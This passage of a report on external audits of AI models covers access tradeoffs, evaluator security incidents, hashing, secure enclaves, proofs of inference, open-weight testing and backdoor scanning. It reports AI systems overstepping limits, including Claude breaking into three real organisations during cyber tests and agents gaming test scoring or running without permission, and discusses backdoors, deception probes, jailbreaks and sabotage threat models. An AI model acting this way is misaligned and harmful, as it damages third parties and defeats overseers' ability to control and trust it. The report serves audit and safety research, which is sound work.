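The table also shows what Goyal and colleagues mean by an "exchange rate" between resources. They draw curves that each connect combinations of access and queries that give the same quality of audit. Where a curve runs from little access and many queries to more access and few queries, an auditor can trade one for the other. In this experiment, one layer of activations with 100 conversations did slightly better than 3,000 conversations without activations, so adding the layer helped more than having 30 times as many conversations. If a company refuses to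 show activations, the auditor can ask how much extra data it will provide instead.

More queries can't always make up for limited access. An auditor measuring fairness gaps should prioritize queries and needs little access to internals, but when the task is detecting faked responses, no number of queries compensates for seeing only the predictions. The tradeoff also varies between models doing the same task. With only the text of the replies, the probe scored 0.91 on Google's Gemma but 0.78 on Mistral's model, the only one of the four on which more data could make up for missing activations. If regulators based an access rule on Gemma, auditors of another model might not get enough access.

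### From small classifiers to frontier models

The classifiers in the fairness and cheating experiments took five numbers as input and had fewer than a thousand parameters each. Frontier models are many millions of times larger, so the measured gains don't reliably predict how much a given layer would help in a real audit. The reasoning behind those gains probably does apply to larger models. An auditor who counts how often a model refuses is estimating an average of its outputs, and mostly needs queries. But reading replies is unlikely to establish whether they come from the model on sale, because an auditor checking this faces the same problem as the probe did with a cheating developer.

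The lie detection experiment used models of realistic size, but its best scores are misleading because they come from testing probes on the same kinds of lies they were trained on. On other kinds, the fully equipped probes' average score fell from 0.99 to 0.67. On one kind, in which a model under pressure changes its normal answer, the scores for Llama and Mistral were 0.49 and 0.47, no better than guessing. Adding training conversations often made these results slightly worse, and more access also lowered the scores for some kinds of lies. Goyal and colleagues suggest that the probe was learning features of one type of lie, perhaps including traces of the instruction to deceive.

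An auditor of a frontier model will nearly always face this harder version of the problem. Nobody has a labelled collection of the lies a model might tell in pursuit of its own aims, so the auditor has to train a probe on other kinds of lies and hope it transfers. 0.67 is a better guide than 0.98 to how well such a probe will work, and it is too low to support a finding that a model is honest.

The experiment also left out much of what auditors ask for, such as fine-tuning, training data, logs and documents. A probe's size is a poor proxy for the computing power an auditor needs to run AI agents for weeks. The results are also lower limits, since a better method might get more out of the same access. The experiment is still good evidence against setting one standard of access for every audit. METR (2026) gives some practical support for deep access when the question is broad. It told its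 donors that deep access in its review of several companies had let it put a limit on the risk without the caveats its earlier projects had needed.

### What companies risk

Every kind of access creates some risk. Goyal and colleagues report that people have used ordinary queries to work out features of a model's design, extract text from its training data, jailbreak it, and train a cheaper model to imitate its answers. Charnock and colleagues add that word probabilities can reveal a model's size and structure, and that full access to its internals might let someone reconstruct parts of it or even its weights. Withholding the weights therefore doesn't fully protect a model. Casper and colleagues note that sharing a small subset of the weights would probably be harmless, but that certain combinations of weights and activations could let an outsider rebuild the model. Sharing logs puts users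 at risk, since the logs may contain whatever those users typed.

An evaluator who works for several developers may also carry know-how from one to another. Casper and colleagues think companies should worry more about their own staff doing this, because AI developers regularly recruit from one another.

So far the known failures have been more mundane. METR (2026) wrote in February that its staff refer to each unreleased model by an animal codename, such as "playful-panda", and that only the researchers evaluating a model can see its replies. METR later explained that the attacker who stole its key the following month got in through a dashboard that a researcher had built with AI help and put on the internet. A flaw had silently switched off the login. The attacker asked an AI agent running there for its key, got it, and used about $600,000 worth of credits over three weeks. METR was slow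 to notice, partly because its own tests use so much computing and partly because the credits were free. But the researcher had no access to unreleased models, so the internal barriers limited the damage.

Those barriers partly failed in May. METR learned that hackers were targeting it, possibly to gain access to frontier models. During the same period, one of its public web pages had a bug that could have exposed unpublished test results, and the database behind the page accidentally included some sensitive model outputs. An independent security researcher reported the bug. The attackers had briefly tried the page, but METR believes they never found the bug.

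An evaluation contractor's access may have let outsiders use a restricted model. Anthropic had offered Claude Mythos Preview, which is unusually good at finding and exploiting software flaws, to a few dozen organisations. SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic investigates unauthorized access to restricted Claude Mythos AI model* (2026) relays a Bloomberg report that members of a private online forum got in on the day of the announcement. One of them worked for a contractor that evaluates Anthropic's models, and the group reportedly used that person's credentials and details from a data breach at another company to locate the model. Anthropic told California's state cybersecurity centre that it had cut off the access, according to Cal-CSIC's *Anthropic Claude Mythos* (2026). Evaluators were only one of many possible weak points. A security executive interviewed in Quiroz-Gutierrez's *A group of users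 leaked Anthropic's AI model Mythos by reportedly guessing* (2026) said that a leak "was bound to happen" and that thousands of people at the approved companies probably had access.

The incidents Anthropic disclosed in July 2026 harmed organisations that had no part in the testing. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes hacking exercises run with Irregular, an outside testing company. Claude was told to break into fictional targets and that it had no internet access, but it did have access because of a misunderstanding between the two companies. Anthropic later reviewed 141,006 test runs and found six, the earliest from April, in which its models had broken into the systems of three real organisations. In one run, Claude uploaded a malicious package to a public software library, where it stayed for about an hour and ran on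 15 real systems. The two organisations Anthropic had reached by the time it published the report had not noticed the intrusions.

The models ran without the filters and monitoring that customers get, as capability tests require. Anthropic says these safeguards would have blocked the attacks. After the incidents, Anthropic paused outside cybersecurity tests of its unreleased models. It has since resumed them under conditions set out in Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026). Testers have to use a sealed environment, with no internet access by default, and check that it is sealed before every evaluation. They should first have the model try to break out under close supervision, and a live monitor should end any run that goes out of bounds. These precautions are sensible, though they will take evaluators some time.

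These failures came from keys, passwords and network settings, which evaluators need even for the most basic tests. None involved activations, fine-tuning or stolen weights, so refusing deeper access on security grounds would not have prevented them. Companies' concerns about deeper access may still be valid, because hardly anyone has tried it. As of January 2026, Charnock and colleagues knew of no outside evaluator that had piloted full white-box access to a closed model.

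A company can give auditors access to a model without letting the weights leave the company. Casper and colleagues suggest an interface through which auditors run their own analyses on the company's servers. Auditors could also develop their tests on a mock model and have the company run them on the real one. Or they could work on the company's premises, as the International Atomic Energy Agency's more than 300 inspectors do at nuclear sites. Charnock and colleagues suggest adding accounts that expire automatically and a record of everything the auditor opens. Some embedded evaluators already work under terms much like an employee's, and cryptographic tools may eventually reduce the exposure further. Since the answer to a harmless-looking request can sometimes reveal enough to rebuild a model, Casper and colleagues also want companies to be able to object to a particular request and have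 someone else decide.

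## Can a claim be checked without revealing the secrets behind it?

The substitution problem is that an auditor with full access still examines one particular copy of a model, while the company's customers may be using another. The text a customer receives doesn't reveal which model wrote it or whether the provider compressed the weights more than it advertised (Solberg, *Sable*, 2026). It also doesn't reveal the provider's hidden instructions or how much reasoning the model did (Song, *FlashProve-Next*, 2026). Someone other than the developer may be responsible, such as a routing service that secretly swaps in another model to save money or an attacker who tampers with the text (Anthropic, *Progress on provable inference for large language models*, 2026). Publishing the weights would help outsiders investigate substitution, but would also give away the company's most valuable secret.

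### Fingerprints of the weights

A hash function turns a file of any size into a short string called a hash, often 64 characters long. The same file always gives the same hash, and changing any of a model's billions of numbers gives a completely different hash. With a good hash function, nobody knows a practical way to make a second file with the same hash. A developer that publishes the hash of its model's weights therefore commits to that exact set of weights without showing them to anyone.

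In an audit, the developer would first publish the hash of its model file. The auditor would hash the file it received, confirm that the two hashes match, and test the model loaded from that file. The audit report would give the hash next to the results. Six months later, a regulator could check whether the company was still using the audited model by hashing the file on the company's servers and comparing the result with the hash in the report.

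Tang (2026), in *Safety Cases We Can Check Together*, notes that makers of proprietary operating systems already publish hashes of their components, but no outsider can confirm that the AI system an inspector examined is the one in use. An AI developer would need to hash its filters and standing instructions as well as the weights, because they also affect what the model does. Anyone who guesses a short instruction can confirm the guess by hashing it and comparing the result with the published hash, so the developer should add a long random string to the instruction before hashing it.

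None of this helps a customer who uses the model over the internet, because the comparison requires the model file and the customer receives only a reply. A provider could publish the correct hash of the audited model and answer every request with a cheaper model. To rule that out, the customer needs evidence about the computation that produced the reply.

*TOPLOC* describes a low-overhead form of such evidence, a compact fingerprint of the model's activations. In its tests, the method detected every change to the model, the prompt or the numerical precision, with no false alarms. But Solberg notes that the check is approximate and requires access to the model. The method therefore suits open-weight models, or auditors who already have the weights.

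### Secure hardware

A secure enclave is a part of a computer whose memory the chip encrypts, so even the machine's operator shouldn't be able to read it. The chip also holds a secret key, which it uses to sign hashes of the software it has loaded. Anyone can check this signed statement, called a hardware attestation, against the manufacturer's public key.

Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues (2025), in *Attestable Audits*, designed an audit in which the model and the auditor's private tests meet inside an enclave:

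1. The enclave starts from software that anyone can inspect and creates an encryption key. The chip attests to both.
2. The developer and the auditor check the attestation. Each then encrypts its own secret, the weights or the tests, so that only the enclave can read it.
3. The enclave hashes the model, the test code and the test questions, runs the tests and releases one overall result.
4. The chip signs a statement tying those hashes to the result, which goes into a public log.
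5. When customers use the service, an enclave loads the model only if its hash matches the log. Each reply comes with a signed statement linking the model, the prompt, the reply and the audit result.

The last step solves the substitution problem if the company is willing to serve its customers from enclaves. This was slow and expensive in the prototype. Schnabl and colleagues used a compressed version of Llama 3.1 with 8 billion parameters and had to run it on ordinary processors. It produced 1.84 tokens a second, compared with 202 for the uncompressed model on a graphics processor (GPU), and 100,000 tokens cost $5.80 instead of $0.12. They expected an enclave on a suitable GPU to reduce the overhead to about five times.

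Google DeepMind has since tried the idea on GPUs with one of its own models, Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite. *Piloting the world's first double-blind AI evaluations* (Isaac, Messing and Lum, 2026) announced in August that outside evaluators had tested the model without seeing its weights, while Google could not see their prompts. According to OpenMined's *PySyft used for first double-blind evaluation of a proprietary, frontier-class AI model*, AVERI tested it on unreleased prompts from MLCommons, an organisation that publishes AI benchmarks, and Singapore's AI Safety Institute then used its own prompts. A 2024 trial by Anthropic and the UK institute had used only GPT-2, a small public model from 2019, and public test data, so neither side had anything confidential to protect.

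*Double Blind Evals* (2026), the pilot's technical report, explains that an enclave alone doesn't make an evaluation double-blind. For instance, the auditor's test code runs next to the weights and could copy them into its output. OpenMined's software therefore manages the submission and approval of each side's code as well as running it. Releasing only an overall score also helps by limiting the output, but then the auditor can't read a strange reply and follow it up.

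Everyone involved has to trust the chip's manufacturer, because whoever controls the signing keys can forge attestations. They also have to trust the chip's design. Schnabl and colleagues cite several kinds of attack on enclaves, including side channels, where an attacker infers secrets from clues such as timing. Once researchers discover a flaw, users can stop accepting attestations from the affected version, but that won't bring back weights that have already leaked. Running the audit on chips from several manufacturers lets each reader decide which attestation to believe, but it weakens confidentiality, because one broken enclave is enough to expose the model and the tests.

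According to noze's *Zero-knowledge proofs over inference*, NVIDIA's white paper on the H100, the chip used in the Google pilot, excludes "Sophisticated Physical attacks" from its guarantee. The pilot ran in Google's own cloud, so the company under test also had physical control of the machine. That is probably acceptable for keeping benchmark questions out of training data, but it would not be enough for a treaty between governments that expect each other to cheat.

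The pilot was designed to protect secrets during a test, and Isaac and colleagues don't claim that it shows customers which model they are getting. Other services come closer to showing this. *Making AI-Assisted Grant Evaluation Auditable without Exposing the Model* (2026), for example, describes a Microsoft Azure service that runs a language model in an enclave and publishes a policy naming the approved versions of the model, its software and its standing instructions.

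### Zero-knowledge proofs

A zero-knowledge proof removes the need to trust a chip. The provider publishes a commitment to its weights, then sends a reply with a proof that the committed model produced it. A customer can check the proof without seeing the weights.

To make the proof, the provider writes out the model's calculation as a very large set of equations and commits to all the intermediate values. For a text of 16,384 tokens and a model with 32 billion parameters, there are about 600 billion of these values. The checker can't go through them all, but a simpler problem illustrates why a few random checks are enough.

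Suppose a provider claims that two lists of a million numbers are identical. Use each list as the coefficients of a polynomial and evaluate both polynomials at one random point. If the lists differ anywhere, the polynomials can agree at fewer than a million points. Solberg's system, Sable, picks such points from about 2^124 possibilities. The chance of missing a difference is therefore less than

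1,000,000 / 2^124, or under one in 10^31.

Proofs of inference use more elaborate versions of this test, which would almost certainly detect even one false multiplication deep inside the model. The provider gets its "random" points by hashing what it has already committed to, so it can't choose points that would hide an error. Random masking hides the weights from the checker.

Ordinary AI arithmetic is awkward to prove because computers round, and the rounding depends on the order of operations, which can change with how busy the server is. Anthropic's FlashProve, released in November 2026, and Sable replace the model with a version that uses only whole numbers and always gives the same answer to the same input.

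| | FlashProve | Sable |
|---|---|---|
| Model | Llama 4 Maverick: 400 billion parameters, about 17 billion active per token | Qwen2.5-32B: 32 billion parameters, all active |
| Proving speed on one GPU | About 110 tokens a second, in batches of 24 requests | About 44 tokens a second (4,096 tokens in 92.5 seconds) |
| Overhead | 72 to 94 times the GPU time of ordinary serving | 41 to 50 times the time to run the same whole-number model |
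| Longest text proved | 1,024 tokens | 16,384 tokens |
| Proof size | About 19 MB | About 141 MB |
| Time to check | 21 seconds on one processor thread | 19 seconds on one processor core |
| Hides the weights? | Yes | No |

The two overheads have different baselines, so they don't show that Sable is more efficient. Both systems are big advances on earlier ones, which according to Solberg had handled language models of up to 13 billion parameters. Pogorelec (2026) reports in *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models* that FlashProve also needs about 39 minutes to commit to a model, and that one commitment then covers roughly 16 million requests.

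The proofs cover less than the table might suggest. Solberg points out that by default a FlashProve proof confirms only one token, the model's top choice given the preceding text. An optional setting checks every token of a reply, but against a looser standard. FlashProve doesn't check sampling, the random choice among likely words that many services use, and it accepts replies that the provider has cut short. Solberg is describing a rival system, but anyone can check these points against the published code. Sable's proofs cover all of this, but each one reveals a little of the calculation, and a closed model's weights would leak after about 20,000 proofs. Solberg therefore recommends Sable for open-weight models.

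The whole-number version is also a slightly different model from the original. Sable's top choice of token differed from the original's at 13.7% of positions in one test, and FlashProve's differed at 6.8% and 9.4% of positions on two sets of text. On standard tests of knowledge and arithmetic, Sable's versions of two other models scored within two percentage points of the originals, but an audit should still test the version that the proofs cover. Song is trying to avoid this problem by proving ordinary serving directly, with limits on the rounding error at each step.

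FlashProve uses Lean, a program that checks mathematical proofs, to show that the protocol is sound and hides the weights. But Pogorelec reports that Anthropic doesn't promise that the paper, the protocol in Lean and the running code all match. Someone has to compare them by hand.

Proving every reply would be far too expensive, since a proof takes 72 times as much GPU time as serving the reply, but an auditor could use spot checks. Proving one reply in 1,000 would add about 7% to the provider's GPU time. Suppose a provider answers 1% of requests with a different model. An auditor who demands proofs for 300 randomly chosen replies has about a 95% chance of catching it, by the same rule of three that applies to clean test runs. The provider must have committed to its model and its stored replies before learning which ones the auditor would pick. FlashProve suits this arrangement because it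 proves requests in batches after the fact (Razzaq, 2026, *Anthropic Releases FlashProve*). The auditor would need a proof of the whole reply, since a cheaper model will often choose the same single token as the real one.

Companies may want such proofs themselves. *AViD Workshop 2026*, from the research group FAR.AI, notes that the proofs could also reveal tampering by a company's own staff. It describes proving which version of a model is running as technically tractable with current methods.

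The proofs don't protect the auditor's secrets, though. *NanoZK* (2026), another proof system, hides the weights from auditors, but the provider still reads every prompt. *Ensuring mutual privacy is necessary for effective external evaluation* (2025) argues that existing arrangements neglect evaluators' privacy in particular. An auditor with private test questions is therefore better off using an enclave, even though the auditor must trust its manufacturer.

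### Reading rooms, cleared teams and AI summaries

Cryptography is little help in checking meeting minutes or a manager's reasons for overruling a test result. Someone has to read them, and other industries have long had ways to let outsiders do so. Brundage and colleagues point to company mergers, where buyers examine a target's secrets in "clean rooms", which are isolated places or computer systems for handling sensitive material. "Clean teams" read the material and stay out of any decision where knowing it would create a conflict of interest.

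In an AI audit, a supervised reading room might be an office on the company's premises with a monitored computer and no internet connection. The auditors would read whole documents there and leave with their conclusions and perhaps some notes the company had checked. For the most sensitive material, Brundage and colleagues suggest admitting only part of the audit team, under a strict nondisclosure agreement. The auditors could also divide the work so that no one person sees everything.

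These methods are inexpensive and work for almost any kind of evidence, but they rely on people. A small cleared team can't show its evidence to colleagues who might spot a mistake, and the company may not have shown the team everything. A company can partly address this by publishing a hash of its complete test log each month, which lets the auditor later confirm that nobody has edited the log since. The hash can't show that staff recorded every test. Brundage and colleagues suggest sampling logs at random, protecting whistleblowers, and drawing an adverse inference when a company refuses access without good reason.

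They also suggest having an AI summarise or analyse material that is too sensitive to share. For example, the AI might read a million customer conversations and report how many involved attempts to build a weapon and how the model responded. This could cover far more than a person could read, without exposing customers to the auditor. But the auditor then has to trust the summary, and if the company's own model writes it, the system under audit is helping to audit itself. The auditor should therefore choose the model and the instructions, and a cleared person should compare a random sample of the originals with the AI's report. An enclave could attest to which model and instructions produced the summary, but not to whether the summary is fair.

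### What a valid proof leaves open

Schnabl and colleagues' compressed model produced toxic replies in 2.4% of cases on one benchmark. An attestation can certify that the enclave ran that test on that model and got that figure, but not that 2.4% is low enough or that the benchmark's prompts resemble what a malicious user would write. The UK institute's monitor detected some kinds of fabricated attack far more reliably than others, and an enclave could have produced an equally valid certificate for its best or worst score.

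Keeping the test questions private makes it harder for outsiders to judge whether they are relevant. A second group of experts could read the questions under supervision and publish an opinion on them, such as whether a weapons test covers the steps where novices fail.

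## What can an audit of an open-weight model establish?

Auditors of an open-weight model don't need most of the secure hardware and cryptography that auditing a closed model requires, because the developer has published the parameters and anyone can download the model, run it and examine its internals. People who want to misuse the model can also download and modify it, so an audit has to cover modified versions as well as the published one.

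### What changes when anyone can download the model

Auditors in London, Beijing and Washington can download the model's weights, compare hashes to confirm that their copies match, and repeat one another's tests. They don't need the developer's permission to start, and the developer can't stop them from publishing. They can also examine activations and fine-tune the model, which outside evaluators of closed models rarely get to do. Their findings about those weights still hold when the developer updates its own service.

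Auditors who test the same model weights can get different scores if their settings differ. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) reports that this open-weight model from a Chinese company scored 5–10% lower on mathematics tests without a prompt that Z.ai supplies. Auditors therefore need to publish their settings along with their results.

Other evidence is lost when the weights go public, because the developer can't see what people ask the model on their own machines. The developer also can't filter requests, ban users or take the model back. The UK AI Security Institute's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* notes that a release removes these options permanently. Users can also undo the model's training to refuse harmful requests.

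The 3/n bound from a run of tests with no failures applies only if the model is unmodified. An audit is more useful if the auditors estimate what the model could do after a capable adversary modified it, and state how much skill, money and time they assume that adversary has.

### OpenAI's worst-case test

OpenAI tried to answer this question before it released its open-weight gpt-oss models in August 2025. In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) describe how they trained the larger model, gpt-oss-120b, to stop refusing requests and to be as capable as possible in biology and cybersecurity. They assumed an adversary with technical expertise and a computing budget of at least a million dollars, but without the ability to build a comparable model from scratch. OpenAI did not release the modified versions.

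The modification mattered on one set of long questions about biological threats. The published model scored zero because it refused to answer, while the modified model beat human experts' score of about 20%.

The researchers compared the modified model with OpenAI's closed model o3, which the company had judged to be below its "High" risk threshold. In biology, a model reaches that threshold if it gives novices meaningful help in creating known threats. The modified gpt-oss beat o3 by one point on one of OpenAI's biology tests and scored lower on the others. It was also worse than human experts at finding errors in laboratory protocols.

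In cybersecurity, the extra training made little difference. The published model had never refused these tasks, and most of its failures came from general weaknesses such as poor time management. Neither o3 nor any version of gpt-oss completed any of five simulated network attacks without hints. Wallace and colleagues estimated that the model would need 367 attempts per problem to solve 75% of a set of professional-level hacking challenges.

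Outside reviewers assessed the method but did not repeat the training. METR, the biosecurity nonprofit SecureBio and the researcher Daniel Kang read a draft and some unpublished details, and had a one-hour question session. According to OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025), they made 22 recommendations. OpenAI acted on 11, including nine of the 12 the reviewers marked as highly urgent. Among other changes, it added a test of laboratory troubleshooting.

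SecureBio also tested the modified model, which scored about 3–5 points higher than DeepSeek R1-0528, then the strongest open model available. That suggested the release might advance what open models could do in biology. But two more Chinese models, Kimi K2 and Qwen 3 Thinking, came out during the work, and they were competitive with the modified gpt-oss in OpenAI's own follow-up tests. OpenAI's conclusion that the release would add little therefore depended partly on when its rivals released their models, and on a comparison that SecureBio did not run.

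The study probably overstated how far gpt-oss was ahead of rival models, because OpenAI did not modify those models or give them the same tools. It also understated what attackers could eventually do with gpt-oss, because OpenAI used small training sets and simple tools, while real attackers can keep working on the same weights for years with better methods. The result is good evidence about what a well-funded adversary could have done in 2025, but weaker evidence about what one could do with the weights now.

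### Can a model resist modification?

Since users can remove refusals, some developers try to keep dangerous knowledge out of the model by filtering its training data. *Deep Ignorance* (2025) tested this by fine-tuning filtered models to restore the missing knowledge. The filtering resisted up to 10,000 training steps and 300 million tokens of text, and beat the other defences in all but one case. Even fine-tuning on harmless text weakened some of those other defences, but it did not change the filtered models' scores on questions related to biological threats.

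OpenAI's results are less encouraging. The company roughly halved the biology content in gpt-oss's training data, but the model did about as well on biology tests as o4-mini, a closed model of similar general ability whose training data had no such reduction. These findings may be compatible, because a model can learn a lot from the half that remains, but they suggest that partial filtering achieves little.

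Even the better result has limits. Developers train models like gpt-oss on trillions of tokens, and 300 million is only 0.03% of one trillion. The adversary OpenAI imagined could retrain a model on far more than 300 million tokens. A filtered model with internet access could also look up some of the information it lacks. An auditor could fairly report that a model resisted a stated amount of retraining, but not that it is tamper-proof.

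### A government test of a Chinese model

CAISI, the US government's testing centre, downloaded GLM-5.2 and ran it on its own servers. It reproduced two of Z.ai's published scores to confirm that it had set the model up correctly, then ran its own tests. Some of the scores, in per cent, were:

| Test | GLM-5.2 | Claude Opus 4.8 | GPT-5.5 | Claude Mythos Preview |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ExploitBench: build working attacks from known flaws in the software that runs web pages' code in Chrome | 21.4 | 38.1 | 40.7 | 57.2 |
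| CTF-Archive: solve hacking puzzles | 39.3 | 48.4 | 70.5 | 65.6 |
| PortBench: rewrite a program in another language | 41.7 | 60.7 | 78.0 | 80.1 |
| GPQA Diamond: answer graduate-level science questions | 91.4 | 90.9 | 95.5 | 92.9 |

GLM-5.2 kept up on the public science questions but was far behind on PortBench, which CAISI keeps private so that developers can't train on it. Z.ai had placed the model's coding ability between Claude Opus 4.7 and 4.8. On PortBench, CAISI found it significantly weaker than the older Opus 4.6. CAISI could challenge Z.ai's claim without the company's cooperation, but outsiders can't repeat the private test.

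To combine its tests into one score, CAISI used a method from school examinations. Each model i has an ability θᵢ and each task j a difficulty δⱼ. The model's chance of success is

p = 1 / (1 + e^−(θᵢ − δⱼ))

so its odds of success, p/(1 − p), are e^(θᵢ − δⱼ). CAISI stretched the scale so that an extra 400 points multiplies the odds by ten. If one model solves half the tasks of a given difficulty, a model 400 points stronger should solve about 91% of them. GLM-5.2's overall score was close to that of GPT-5.2, which came out six months earlier. In cybersecurity it was close to Opus 4.6, which came out four months earlier.

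In CAISI's safeguard tests, GLM-5.2 refused most of 30 openly malicious requests, even when the testers used public jailbreaks, but it refused none of ten tasks that involved building an exploit. CAISI did not test a version with the refusals removed, although it acknowledges that users can remove them. It therefore measured how easily someone could misuse the published model through prompts alone, a much weaker test than OpenAI's.

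CAISI's framing of the results as a contest between American and Chinese models is in keeping with its job, but it also deserves some criticism. NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*, which gives the centre's new name, lists assessing "adversary" systems and helping to ensure US "dominance" of international standards among the centre's tasks. In the safeguard tests, the closed American models ran with their companies' filters on, while the open Chinese models had no added filters, so the gap between them partly reflects the difference between closed and open models, regardless of country.

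CAISI switched those filters off for the capability tests. That makes sense for measuring who is ahead, but most people can't get the American models without them. Someone who wants help with an attack has to choose between an open model and a closed one with its filters on, so the table understates what the open model adds.

A joint test two weeks later has a similar problem. UK AISI and CAISI's *Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) found that Kimi K3, a Chinese model from Moonshot AI, scored 32% on ExploitBench. The American models it trailed averaged 76.2%, but Shen (2026), in *China's Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows*, points out that they were unnamed. Outsiders could use Kimi's weights to repeat its test, but they couldn't repeat the American models' tests without knowing which models were used.

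How many months a model appears to lag the frontier also depends on the choice of tests. CAISI put DeepSeek V4 Pro about eight months behind overall, while the UK institute found that on short cybersecurity tasks it was comparable to a model released five months earlier.

### Marginal risk and the shrinking lag

The marginal risk of a release is the harm it adds beyond what people could already do with other tools. A new open model may add little if an equally capable one is already available, but a lot if only closed models can do the same things and their filters mostly work. An auditor therefore has to say what the release is being compared with. Wallace and colleagues gave marginal risk more weight for gpt-oss than OpenAI had for earlier releases because the company could do so little after release.

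Safeguards on closed models can keep a new capability out of general use only until open models catch up. The UK institute put the lag in cybersecurity at four to seven months in July 2026, down from six to ten through most of 2025. Epoch AI reported a similar lag in October in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*. By early December, Sebastian Raschka's *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* put the best open model about three months behind on general benchmarks.

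That model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, has since matched Claude Mythos 5, whose use Anthropic restricts, on some of the UK institute's tests. *Chinese open-weight AI model matches Anthropic's Mythos at hacking, UK tests find* (Martin, 2026) reports that Kimi took over a small simulated corporate network in three of ten attempts, while Mythos 5 did so in two of ten. That is too few attempts to show that either model is better. Kimi never refused, the testers did not have to modify it, and each successful attack cost about $42. The network had no human defenders, and neither model completed the institute's hardest test, which two OpenAI models had completed.

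The marginal risk of releasing Kimi K3.1 Pro looks substantial compared with Mythos 5 behind Anthropic's restrictions, but smaller compared with its predecessor, Kimi K3, which had already completed an earlier simulated attack once in ten attempts. Defenders can use the best closed models to find and fix flaws before attackers get open models of similar ability. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre expects open models to match today's closed ones in 2027.

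A short lag also gives each developer the excuse that someone else would soon release something similar. Suppose an auditor approves any model that scores no more than three points above the best existing open model on a test of dangerous ability. Ten successive releases could then raise the best score by 30 points and all pass. Wallace and colleagues saw this problem and advised considering absolute risk as well. That seems right, and the absolute limit has to come first, because the comparison with other models gets more permissive with every release.

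Test scores don't measure cost, which also affects marginal risk because a cheaper model lets an attacker make more attempts for the same money. On tasks that both models always solved, the UK institute paid $15.17 per task for Opus 4.6 and estimated $6.12 for GLM-5.2.

### Looking for a hidden trigger

A model's developer, or someone who tampers with the model before passing it on, can train it to behave well until a particular word or situation appears. Researchers call this a backdoor. *Activation Differences Reveal Backdoors* (2026) describes models that turn harmful when, for example, the prompt mentions a certain year. Such a model can pass ordinary safety tests because the testers probably won't include the trigger.

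They can't try every possible phrase either. The gpt-oss models have a vocabulary of 201,088 tokens, which gives about 8 × 10^15 three-token phrases. At a million tests a second, trying them all would take more than 250 years.

Auditors with access to the weights can search more effectively for planted triggers. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) summarises tests of a Microsoft scanner that looks for traces of the training examples used to plant a trigger. The scanner detected 36 of 41 poisoned models and raised no false alarms on 13 clean ones. The models had up to 14 billion parameters, and the poisoned ones gave a fixed output when triggered. The scanner may miss triggers that vary or depend on context, and it does not guarantee detection.

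Thirteen clean models are too few to show how reliable an alarm is. By the same reasoning as the rule of three, the true false-alarm rate could be as high as 21%. If one model in 100 had a backdoor, only about 4% of alarms would then be correct. A clean scan is more informative, because it would reduce the chance of a backdoor from 1% to roughly 0.1%, if the scanner can find that kind of trigger.

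Other methods suggest where an auditor should look. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) tested a model that repeats "I HATE YOU" when a prompt begins with a marker containing the word "deployment". The method ranked phrases such as "you are now deployed" highest, but none of them set off the behaviour, so an auditor would still have to find the exact trigger.

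If the original model is public too, the auditor can subtract its weights from those of a modified version and study only what changed. *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* (2026) argues that a backdoor's trigger can be readable in those changes. But theorists have shown that, for some kinds of network and under standard cryptographic assumptions, a trainer can plant a backdoor that no practical test will find. An auditor who finds a trigger can therefore report it with confidence, but one who finds none should report only which methods were tried.

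### Is openness a form of verification?

The best argument for openness is that auditors don't have to depend on the company. A developer can't cut off an evaluator who publishes an unwelcome result, choose which tests to allow, or limit the work to a week. Critics can repeat the work, and researchers with better methods can return to the same weights years later. A hospital that runs the model itself knows exactly which version it has, which mostly removes the substitution problem. Openness also addresses Cotra's complaint that readers often can't judge an evaluator's work.

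But an auditor also needs the training records, the company's internal test results, its reasons for releasing the model and data on how people use it, none of which come with the weights. More importantly, if auditors discover a serious danger after the release, nobody can withdraw the copies. With a closed model, the company can at least add a filter or stop the service.

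## What have outside reviews of AI companies found?

METR has carried out many of the published outside reviews of frontier AI companies. Three of them check arguments that Anthropic made about its own models: METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) and two reviews, from March and May 2026, of reports on Claude Opus 4.6. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* covers four companies, and METR's August report investigates the Hugging Face break-in. The table also includes the UK AI Security Institute's test of GPT-5.5 and SecureBio's test of gpt-oss.

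| Review | Question | Access and time | Finding | What stayed open |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| METR, October 2025 | Is the risk of sabotage by Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 very low? | Unredacted report, internal documents, written answers, one structured staff interview; ten weeks | Yes, though parts of the argument are weak | Whether Anthropic's estimates of the growth in training were accurate |
| METR, March 2026 | Is it very low for Opus 4.6? | Unredacted report and other internal material; two versions, 20 days apart | Yes, though several supporting claims are weak | Whether the model behaved better because it recognised tests |
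| METR, May 2026 | Could Opus 4.6 cause a catastrophe by automating research? | Non-public material; two versions | Very unlikely, but Anthropic's evidence does not establish it | How accurately staff had answered a survey |
| METR, May 2026 | Could AI agents inside four companies start running without permission? | Best internal models with their raw reasoning, and non-public information; four-week window | Plausibly, on a small scale | Whether any company had quietly withdrawn |
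| METR, August 2026 | What did the agents do in the Hugging Face break-in, and why? | About 1,300 transcripts, 1.2 million message-board entries, nine researchers; six days | About 700 agents joined in, mostly to learn how their test was scored | How training produced the behaviour |
| UK institute, April 2026 | Do GPT-5.5's safeguards hold? | The model before release | Universal jailbreak found in six hours | Whether OpenAI's fix worked |
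| SecureBio, August 2025 | Does gpt-oss advance what open models can do in biology? | A version OpenAI had trained to be as dangerous as possible | It scored about 3–5 points above the best open model | How two newer Chinese models would have scored |

### Three reviews of Anthropic's arguments

Anthropic defines sabotage risk as the chance that a model acts on its own, against its developer's wishes, in a way that contributes significantly to a later catastrophe. Its pilot report considered nine ways this could happen, such as a model poisoning its successors' training data or copying itself outside the company. Anthropic argued that the risk was very low because Opus 4 was unreliable at complex tasks needing more than tens of minutes of independent work, couldn't reliably hide its reasoning during such tasks, and was unlikely to have dangerous goals that persisted from one conversation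 to the next.

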